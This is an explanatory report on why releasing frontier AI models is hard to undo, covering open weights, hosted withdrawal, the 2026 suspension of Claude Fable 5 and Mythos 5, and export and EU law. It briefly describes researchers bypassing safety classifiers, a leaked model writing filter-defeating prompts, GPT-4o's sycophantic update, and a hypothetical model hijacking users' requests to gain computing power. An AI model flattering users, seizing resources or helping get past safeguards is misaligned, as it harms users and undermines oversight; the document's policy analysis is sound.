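# Mechanisms that make releasing a frontier AI model difficult to undo

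## What a release hands out and what undoing it would require

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer releases it by letting people outside the company use it, and withdraws it by ending or restricting that access. A developer might withdraw a model because testers discover that it helps criminals break into computer networks, for example, or because a government orders it off the market. How much withdrawal achieves depends on what the release gave people and what they have done with it since.

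### Weights and inference

Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of small calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, developers train a network by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The main stage of this training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

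Training a frontier model is expensive, and it produces a file of numbers called weights. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 405 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up about 405 gigabytes, which fits on the disk of a good laptop.

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer turns the user's words into numbers, passes them through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights as it goes, and turns the result back into words, a fragment at a time. None of this alters the file, so a copy performs exactly as well as the original. The weights have to fit in the memory of fast chips, which are expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Although that is a lot of money for a student, it is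 very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

### Who holds the file

Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests through a web page, or their software sends them through an API (an interface between programs), and they receive only the model's answers. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, at any time after release the developer can still monitor use, cap the number of requests, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model.

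When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download the model, and the developer cannot control copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model (train it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost), remove its refusals, compress it and pass the result on, all without telling anyone. A licence may forbid some of this, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licences are very effective, and cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited it. A host can give every user a fix at once, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, whereas a fix to published weights reaches only those who choose to install it.

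Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can never unpublish them. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes models openly, so the admission does not come from opponents of open release. Hosted access has some option value, the added value of being able to change a decision after learning more, because the developer can still choose to publish the weights later.

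A staged release adds users, abilities or rights in steps, with a decision before each new step. Who holds the weights therefore depends on the date. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). During those eleven days, Moonshot could have cancelled the release. OpenAI took far longer with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing it in four sizes and publishing the largest weights 264 days after the announcement.

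### Four things a release gives out

Imagine a company that releases a hosted model called Heron on 1 March. Heron is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. By 1 June, two million people and 3,000 firms use it.

The company has given these people access to Heron, which lets them ask it questions, and it has given them the answers. If Heron answers five million questions a day, users have received 460 million answers by the end of May, and many of those are now in files, emails and databases that the company cannot reach. Rival developers have learned, without using Heron, that a model can do this and that money spent on the same goal is unlikely to be wasted. Users have also changed how they work. A software firm has built a product that calls Heron 40,000 times a day, and the programmers at a hospital have stopped checking code by hand.

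Only access is in the company's power to take back. Had it published the weights, it could not take back even that.

### Stopping access and undoing consequences

Suppose that in May a criminal group used Heron to find a flaw in payroll software and stole the records of 80,000 employees. Heron's developer learns of the theft on 1 June and shuts Heron down. The group can no longer use Heron to find more flaws, but it still has the records, as it would if the developer had released Heron in cautious stages or as a download. Ending access only prevents later use. Undoing the harm would require patching the payroll software, changing bank details and compensating people. Most of this work falls to people other than the developer, and often it cannot be finished.

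Calling a release "reversible" tends to blur the difference between withdrawing a model and undoing the harm it has caused. Hosted access lets a developer limit future harm by withdrawing the model, but a hosted model can contribute to permanent harm within an afternoon. Even weights that nobody can recall may turn out to hurt no one.

Commey's mathematical model of release decisions has separate terms for the harm that accrues while misuse continues and for a one-time loss that persists because nobody can take back what caused it. In this model, withdrawing a release can reduce the ongoing harm from the day the withdrawal takes effect, but it doesn't undo the harm of earlier months. Commey assigns the one-time loss to open weights in the baseline, but also runs cases in which hosted access carries such a loss, since a provider can suffer a break-in or fall under political control.

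### Five routes around a withdrawal

Even the narrower aim of stopping access can fail, or succeed and matter little, for five reasons. People who download published weights copy them, modify them and upload them again, and the developer cannot delete the copies. An intruder or a disloyal employee may steal the weights from a company that never meant to publish them. A rival may train its own model on Heron's answers, a technique known as distillation, and gain part of Heron's ability without access to its weights. Other rivals copy nothing but direct their research toward the same abilities because they now know these are achievable, which is the demonstration effect. Finally, users, firms and public services come to depend on the model, so switching it off hurts them and the developer comes under pressure to leave it on.

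### Four measures

Four quantities describe how well a withdrawal works. The figures for Heron below are invented.

Stopping time is the time from the decision to withdraw a model until the official service stops responding. Heron's maker can close its own website and API in two hours, but a cloud partner that also sells access needs until the next day, so the stopping time is 26 hours.

Residual access is the share of the released capability, from 0 to 1, that outsiders can still use afterwards. To estimate it, the company could take 200 security tasks that Heron performed and count how many of them outsiders can still complete with what they kept from the release. If a rival has trained a model on Heron's answers, and the model can now do 30 of these tasks that it could not do before, residual access is 30/200, or 0.15.

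Replacement time here means the time from the decision to withdraw a model until others offer an equivalent capability, whether or not they learned from the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. Commey reports a more precise figure from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. Heron has been public for three months, so at that pace an equivalent would be free to download one to four months after the withdrawal. This estimate is rough because it relies on one evaluator's findings in one field and compares release dates, not the dates when a given person could put the substitute to use.

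Commey's way of combining the routes is useful here. Give each route a constant rate, the average number of successes per year, and assume that the routes run independently. The rates then add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

average wait = 1 / (rate₁ + rate₂ + …)

Suppose rivals' own research has a rate of 3 a year, distillation 0.75 and theft 0.25. The rates sum to 4, so the average wait is a quarter of a year, or about 91 days. If Heron's maker made theft impossible, the sum would fall to 3.75 and the wait would lengthen by only six days, to 97. This calculation doesn't account for a thief getting Heron itself, at full strength, while everyone else is still working on a substitute. The result also depends heavily on how close the competition is. If rivals' own research would take four years on average (a rate of 0.25), preventing theft would lengthen the wait by more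 than two months.

Commey concedes that the assumption of independence is fragile, because a single published discovery could speed up every rival at once. Commey also insists that each group has its own replacement time. If an intelligence agency can find a substitute within weeks while a small hospital waits a year, withdrawing the model mostly delays the hospital.

Withdrawal cost is the total loss that withdrawing a model imposes on users, the developer and third parties. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that a naive shutdown could cause major disruption to the users, clients and services that depend on a system. If each of Heron's 3,000 firms spends $20,000 on switching to another model, the switching costs $60 million, and refunds add $15 million. The total also includes the harm to patients who wait longer because the hospital's software stopped working, though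 no one has put a price on that harm. O'Brien and colleagues listed five kinds of correction in 2023, and full shutdown is the last of them. The other four restrict particular users, the frequency of use, particular abilities or particular purposes. Heron's maker might block only security work, which would spare most of its customers.

The table compares this case with two others. In the staged case, the company stops the release after the first step, when only 50 vetted firms have hosted access. In the open-weights case, it publishes the model's weights on 1 March and tries to withdraw them on 1 June.

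| Heron (invented figures) | Staged release, halted at 50 firms | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 2 hours | 26 hours | 26 hours |
| Residual access | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Replacement time | 3.7 months | 3 months | 0 |
| Withdrawal cost | $1 million | $75 million | $15 million |

Stopping time is the same for hosted access and open weights because it measures only how quickly the company can close its official service. It is misleading on its own because replacement time falls to zero with open weights, since any hosting firm that kept a copy can offer the same capability on the same day. The cost in the last column is low for the same reason. Most of the 3,000 firms carry on with their own copies, so the withdrawal costs them nothing and has almost no effect. In the staged case, rivals have very few answers to train on, so distillation drops out of the calculation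 and replacement takes about three weeks longer.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Several of the writers above call the release of weights irreversible, and Özcan and colleagues say such models come with "no undo button". They are right about the weights file, but it is less clear whether a whole release is irreversible. Two papers by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, help explain why.

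*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Solaiman based the levels on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Each successive level gives outsiders more to study and leaves the developer less control. The levels describe how a developer intends to release a model, which may differ from what happens. Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also considered it unreliable to restrict downloads to approved people, because researchers share files with colleagues.

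Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, marks a sharp break in the release gradient at the point where weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Irreversibility, in the narrow sense of whether copies can be recalled, is therefore close to all or nothing.

How far a release can be undone depends on who can still use the model after it is withdrawn. *Beyond Release* distinguishes whether a model is available from whether it is accessible, which depends on hardware and money, technical skill, and the model's usefulness for the task. Running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, with the longest inputs it accepts, takes twelve H100 chips, which cost about $300,000. For Kimi K3, Commey notes, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. A developer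 that wants to withdraw a model of that size can ask hosting platforms to take the file down, and Solaiman and colleagues accept that this can limit the reach of malicious users even though existing copies survive. A well-equipped group that saved the file can still run the model after people who need a convenient website to use it have lost access.

The hardware needed to run a large model limits who can use it, but others can lower that requirement after the release. Along with its large R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek published small distilled versions, some of which run on a personal computer. A developer therefore cannot count on its model's size to keep it out of most hands, because once the weights are public it cannot stop others from producing a smaller version.

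## Withdrawing a model that runs on controlled servers

A developer whose model runs on controlled servers has many options short of switching it off. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out these options in a plan modelled on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. They wrote it for models that people reach through an interface, and they concede that the same restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

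### Tools short of a shutdown

The narrowest correction targets particular users. A developer can block their accounts or keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. The maker of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, could close the payroll thieves' accounts within minutes, but the thieves might open new ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who reach a model through another firm's product are harder to trace. An allowlist works better when the attacker is unidentified, because the company can keep the hospital connected while it identifies its other users.

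A developer can also limit use of the model by capping prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly prompt cap because users ask for it. Software agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without a break, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap for everybody except safety-critical customers such as emergency services. This works because the campaign depends on heavy use, but a cap would do very little against a person who needs only one dangerous answer.

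To guard against that person, the developer has to restrict what the model can do. The developer can filter the answers, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it, or retrain it to avoid a subject. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the usual retraining method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them, so a user who finds a new way of asking may still get them. Filtering has to be automatic so that it blocks a dangerous answer before the user reads it.

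A developer can limit how a model is used by banning it from high-stakes applications, offering a narrower version built for one job, or disconnecting it from tools such as a web browser. Enforcing the ban requires the developer to know what its customers are doing, while disconnecting the browser does not.

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback, which means returning customers to an earlier version, mainly as a fallback that keeps customers working while the developer repairs the newer model. Their table of corrections does not list it separately. Rollback helps only if the old version lacks the fault. In one of their scenarios, a company shuts down a model that has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

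In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had made the model sycophantic. The update, fully released on 25 April, led the model to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By the company's account, some testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and the trials with small groups of users looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. Late on 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because its engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Users lost almost nothing in the withdrawal, since they got back a version they had been using that week. But OpenAI could not take back the advice people had already received, and some of them may have acted on it.

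### Shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list four forms of shutdown. A developer can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy the model and its data, or promise not to bring it back until an independent reviewer approves. Only destruction is hard to reverse, and the developer then loses the chance to use or study the model later. Destruction also achieves little if somebody else has a copy.

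Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it had begun producing abusive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022 because it generated fabricated information. Neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate more to withdraw models that customers' products depend on, and they recommend settling in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. They cite as a precedent Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. They also want some shutdowns to happen automatically, because a fault can spread before managers have time to decide.

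A developer may also have to shut down a model because of somebody else's release. In another of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's developer considers keeping trusted customers connected but cuts them off too, because the leaked model might help attackers break into their accounts.

### When other companies serve the model

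Large developers also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish partners that host the model from those that receive access through the developer's API. A developer can cut off an API customer without anyone's help. If the partner runs the model on its own machines, the partner has to stop it or give the developer a way to shut it down.

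They therefore recommend that developers record who has full access to the model and where it runs, and require partners by contract to carry out any correction the developer decides on. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so they could also help trace a harmful deployment when its operator is unknown, and they could shut it down. Both abilities matter for published weights too, since most large deployments run on rented machines.

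Withdrawal affects not only cloud providers but also firms that have built the model into their own products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends checking model names, aliases and fallback settings for software that still calls a suspended model, and asking whether a vendor could still route requests to it. A firm whose product automatically adopts the newest model may not know which model it has been using.

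### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity.

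Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like dangerous security work. Researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, officials told Anthropic on Friday 12 June to fix the problem or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved. A company can switch off a model in that time, but it can hardly train and test a new classifier.

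The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. With such a check, it might have been able to keep them running for Americans.

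The models came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

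Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had to restore the cloud services separately. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes successfully testing the model on Amazon's AI service the same day.

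Anthropic's fix restricts the model's capabilities, but the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It passes these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### How well the suspension worked

Withdrawing the two models took about four hours from the order. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice with the time 12:50 am on 13 June. The site appears to use UTC, which would make it 8:50 pm in Washington, three and a half hours after the order. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud then told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) puts that notice at 01:26 UTC, or 9:26 pm in Washington. These are the times of the announcements, and the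 last request to the models may have gone through somewhat earlier or later.

After the withdrawal, remaining access to the models was probably close to zero, although nobody has published a measurement. The weights stayed on controlled servers, and the models had been public for little more than three days. A rival could have saved their answers in that time to use as training data, but it would have had to start almost immediately.

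Replacement time depends on the capability. For the behaviour in Amazon's report it was zero. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Replacing the underlying model's full ability would take longer if, as Anthropic claims, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, a downloadable equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A closed rival could arrive sooner. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer announced that it was giving new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

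Nobody has added up the losses from the withdrawal. Anthropic spoke of recalling a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Most of them could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so they lost only the difference between two capable models for 18 days, plus the trouble of switching. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued the government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion had a strong reason to describe the harm that way, because it wanted a court to halt the order. Its narrower claim, that its engineers lost their main development tool overnight, is easier to believe. The security teams using Mythos 5 probably lost more per person, because no other model could fully replace it for finding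 flaws before attackers did.

The suspension left several consequences in place:

- Users kept every answer and every piece of code they had received since 9 June. If anyone had used the model to find a flaw in somebody else's software, the flaw remained until its owner fixed it.
- Amazon's researchers and the officials who had seen their report still knew how to get around the original safeguards. A new classifier could make that knowledge useless, but switching the model off for 18 days could not.
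- Rivals had seen what the model could do.
- Customers had learned that a model can disappear in an evening. Legion's chief executive asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

### What a recall should be compared with

Anthropic's tests undermine the most obvious reason for the order, which was to keep attackers from doing what the Amazon report described. Attackers could do the same thing that same evening with other models. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses. The company was judging its own product and had a strong interest in the result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models can check the comparison.

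The government could have had a better reason, which the tests do not address. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using what Anthropic calls the strongest cyber capability available. Officials who learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards in a small way might reasonably have feared a larger breach. Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. On this view, rival models should be compared with what a full bypass would expose, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 may not come close to that.

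The central question is therefore how likely a narrow bypass is to grow into a broad one, and there is not enough public evidence to answer it. Anthropic says that thousands of hours of testing before and around the launch produced no universal jailbreak. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That makes the disruption from the 18-day suspension look disproportionate to its benefit, although the officials who ordered it on 12 June did not yet have all of this evidence.

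Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria are capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools already available), breadth (how many kinds of attack it unlocks), how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score close to zero on capability gain. A regulator could use the same criteria to choose between a recall and a new filter, provided that someone other than the developer does the scoring.

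### Who can order a withdrawal

The Fable order rested on export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the department applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

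Lutnick's letter treated an AI model as controlled technology and answering a foreigner's prompt as an export. Mayer Brown considers both positions new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter's scope is also a weak point, because one of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the restriction applied to foreigners everywhere.

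Users of Fable 5 send prompts and get replies, but never see the weights or the code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department would probably answer that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from compiled software, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, but the rules do not count showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good if distillation is also slow and inefficient, but much weaker if it is cheap.

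No court decided the question. Legion dropped its case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that requires a transparent process and technical evidence.

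Export law would be even harder to use against open weights. The rules exempt software that its maker has widely distributed, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable 5. A developer whose weights anyone can download would have a stronger claim.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has held this power since August 2026. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the model poses a systemic risk, it can make any commitments the provider offers there binding. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product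 in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from those who already have it or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access. If the weights have been published, the developer can take down its own download page, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who saved the file.

A law can also require developers to build in a way to shut a model down, even if no one has ordered a shutdown. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, taking into account the disruption this might cause to critical infrastructure. It defined a full shutdown as covering only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights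 could have complied by closing its own service while other people's copies kept running.

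## How published weights spread and why they cannot be called back

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters, as part of its first open release of a language model in five years. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that favours open release, OpenAI approved this partly because the model trailed the company's best ones. Four months earlier, OpenAI had returned ChatGPT users to an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases and concludes that OpenAI could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b.

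### From one upload to many copies

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a hub, a website that stores models for download. The largest, Hugging Face, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Anyone can download a file from the hub with a browser or a line of code.

A developer that publishes a model's weights learns very little about who obtains them. Hugging Face counts any request for the file as a download, as *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains. A testing program that fetches the same small model every night adds a download each time, while a company that fetches a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) came closer to counting people by allowing one download per user per day and ignoring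 models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, but even these figures don't show who holds a file. Some developers require people to accept a licence before downloading, which identifies the first recipients but not anyone they pass the file to.

Copies soon spread beyond the hub. Other hubs such as ModelScope carry the same models, and cloud companies keep their own copies to serve customers quickly. People can also send the file directly between their own computers over a peer-to-peer network, as they did when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. Such a network has no central server, so no operator can delete the file for everybody.

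Volunteers then compress the model and post the smaller files under their own names. At half a byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to about 200 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. The compressed versions can become more popular than the original. *Darwin Family* (2026), which introduces a set of models built by merging existing ones, reports that by 22 April 2026 the official files had about 33,000 downloads and versions that other people had compressed or repackaged had about 64,000. Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, the biggest share of downloads (16.4%) went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own files.

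Compression also makes copies harder to find. A hub can recognise an exact copy by comparing files, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the file. Researchers are working on marks hidden in the weights that would survive such changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these marks to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a determined person can get around them. It expects the main difficulty to be getting hubs to adopt the marks.

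People make derivative models faster than anyone can review them. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 there were more than 38,000 derivatives of the French company Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers trace derivatives mainly through a tag that names the parent model, so they can easily miss one without the tag. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have altered for that purpose.

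Software makers usually fix a flaw by issuing a corrected version, but this does not fix derivatives of the old one. Suppose Heron's maker had published the weights in March and found a dangerous flaw in June. It could upload a corrected Heron that afternoon, but if other people had made 400 derivatives since March, all 400 would still have the flaw. To remove it, each author would have to repeat their work on the corrected version, and some would have moved on to other projects. Firms that had built a derivative into a product might not know that it descends from Heron.

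Heron's licence could require everyone to install the correction. To enforce it, the company would have to find each holder, show that their model came from Heron, and sue in their country. That might work against a large firm with a public product, but it would do very little against an anonymous account, and criminals are unlikely to be deterred by the threat of a contract lawsuit.

### How quickly downloads build up

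Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 leading open language models. Total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. They also recorded how many downloads particular models had at fixed intervals after release:

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 6.5 million | 10.3 million | 21.5 million |
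| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 5.6 million | 10.4 million | not yet reached |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 90,000 | 385,000 | 732,000 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| MiniMax M2.1 (MiniMax) | 93,000 | 246,000 | 323,000 | 372,000 | not yet reached |

In its first week, gpt-oss-120b drew 429,000 requests to OpenAI's page but only 2% of the downloads of its first half-year. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, but closing the page after that week would not necessarily have prevented the later downloads. The count rises mostly because more people and programs come to the same page, and if it closes they can use another, provided that at least one person has kept a copy and uploaded it.

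### Attempts to take models down

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, which they described as one of the most powerful open language models. They deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people who had already downloaded it uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub.

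At least one company, OctoAI, was already selling access to WizardLM-2 8x22B when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* recounts that the company had only just begun hosting the model. OctoAI kept it running and published its own toxicity results. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model that Microsoft had started from, so anyone searching its service for WizardLM could have missed it. Although Microsoft acted about as fast as a developer can, residual access was still close to 1.

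Runway, a New York company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had released earlier versions, asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. In the public thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face admitted that it did not know what the two companies had agreed, and flagged the model as disputed. Stability AI's lawyers then dropped the request, and the model stayed on the site.

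Runway removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion in August 2024. Stanford researchers had already named it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them, David Thiel, wanted distribution to end for models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway, however, called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

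Copies replaced the original almost at once. In the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user called aki0327 complained of being unable to reach the page and accept the licence, and received the address of another page with the same content. In Longpre and colleagues' figures for models uploaded to the hub between August 2024 and August 2025, one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked second with 2.4% of downloads, and an archive copy had another 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first with 2.8%. Some of these downloads probably come from old programs that someone redirected to the new address. Longpre and colleagues exclude models more than a year old to avoid counting such programs, but their filter doesn't exclude new uploads of old models.

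A hub can also remove models because it objects to them itself. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

In all three cases, the models were small enough or popular enough that volunteers were willing to share copies. Nobody has yet tried to withdraw a frontier model's weights against the wishes of the people holding them. A government that made possession a crime would do more to withdraw a model than Runway did by deleting a page, but it would still have to find the copies.

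### Abilities that appear years later

Published weights never change, but people find better ways to use them. Tests before release can therefore show only what a model does with the methods known at the time.

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In February 2025, a group of researchers released s1, a set of 1,000 questions, each with a long chain of reasoning and an answer. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these examples, and it learned to work through problems at length before answering. Its scores in competition mathematics rose sharply. The procedure isn't specific to Qwen, so anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B and enough hardware could try it at a tiny fraction of what Meta spent on training. Meta could not have tested for this in 2024 because the data did not exist.

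A thousand examples can have this effect because, as Casper and colleagues note, models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. The examples add very little knowledge and mostly teach the model to make better use of what it has already learned.

The s1 paper did not use Llama 3.1 405B, so how much that model would gain is a guess. This also mattered less by then, because DeepSeek had published R1, an open model built for long reasoning, a month earlier. If nobody had published a comparable model, the same Llama weights might have become the best open reasoning model seven months after their release, without Meta doing anything. Residual access, as defined in the first section, would have stayed at 1 throughout, but the capability people had access to would have grown.

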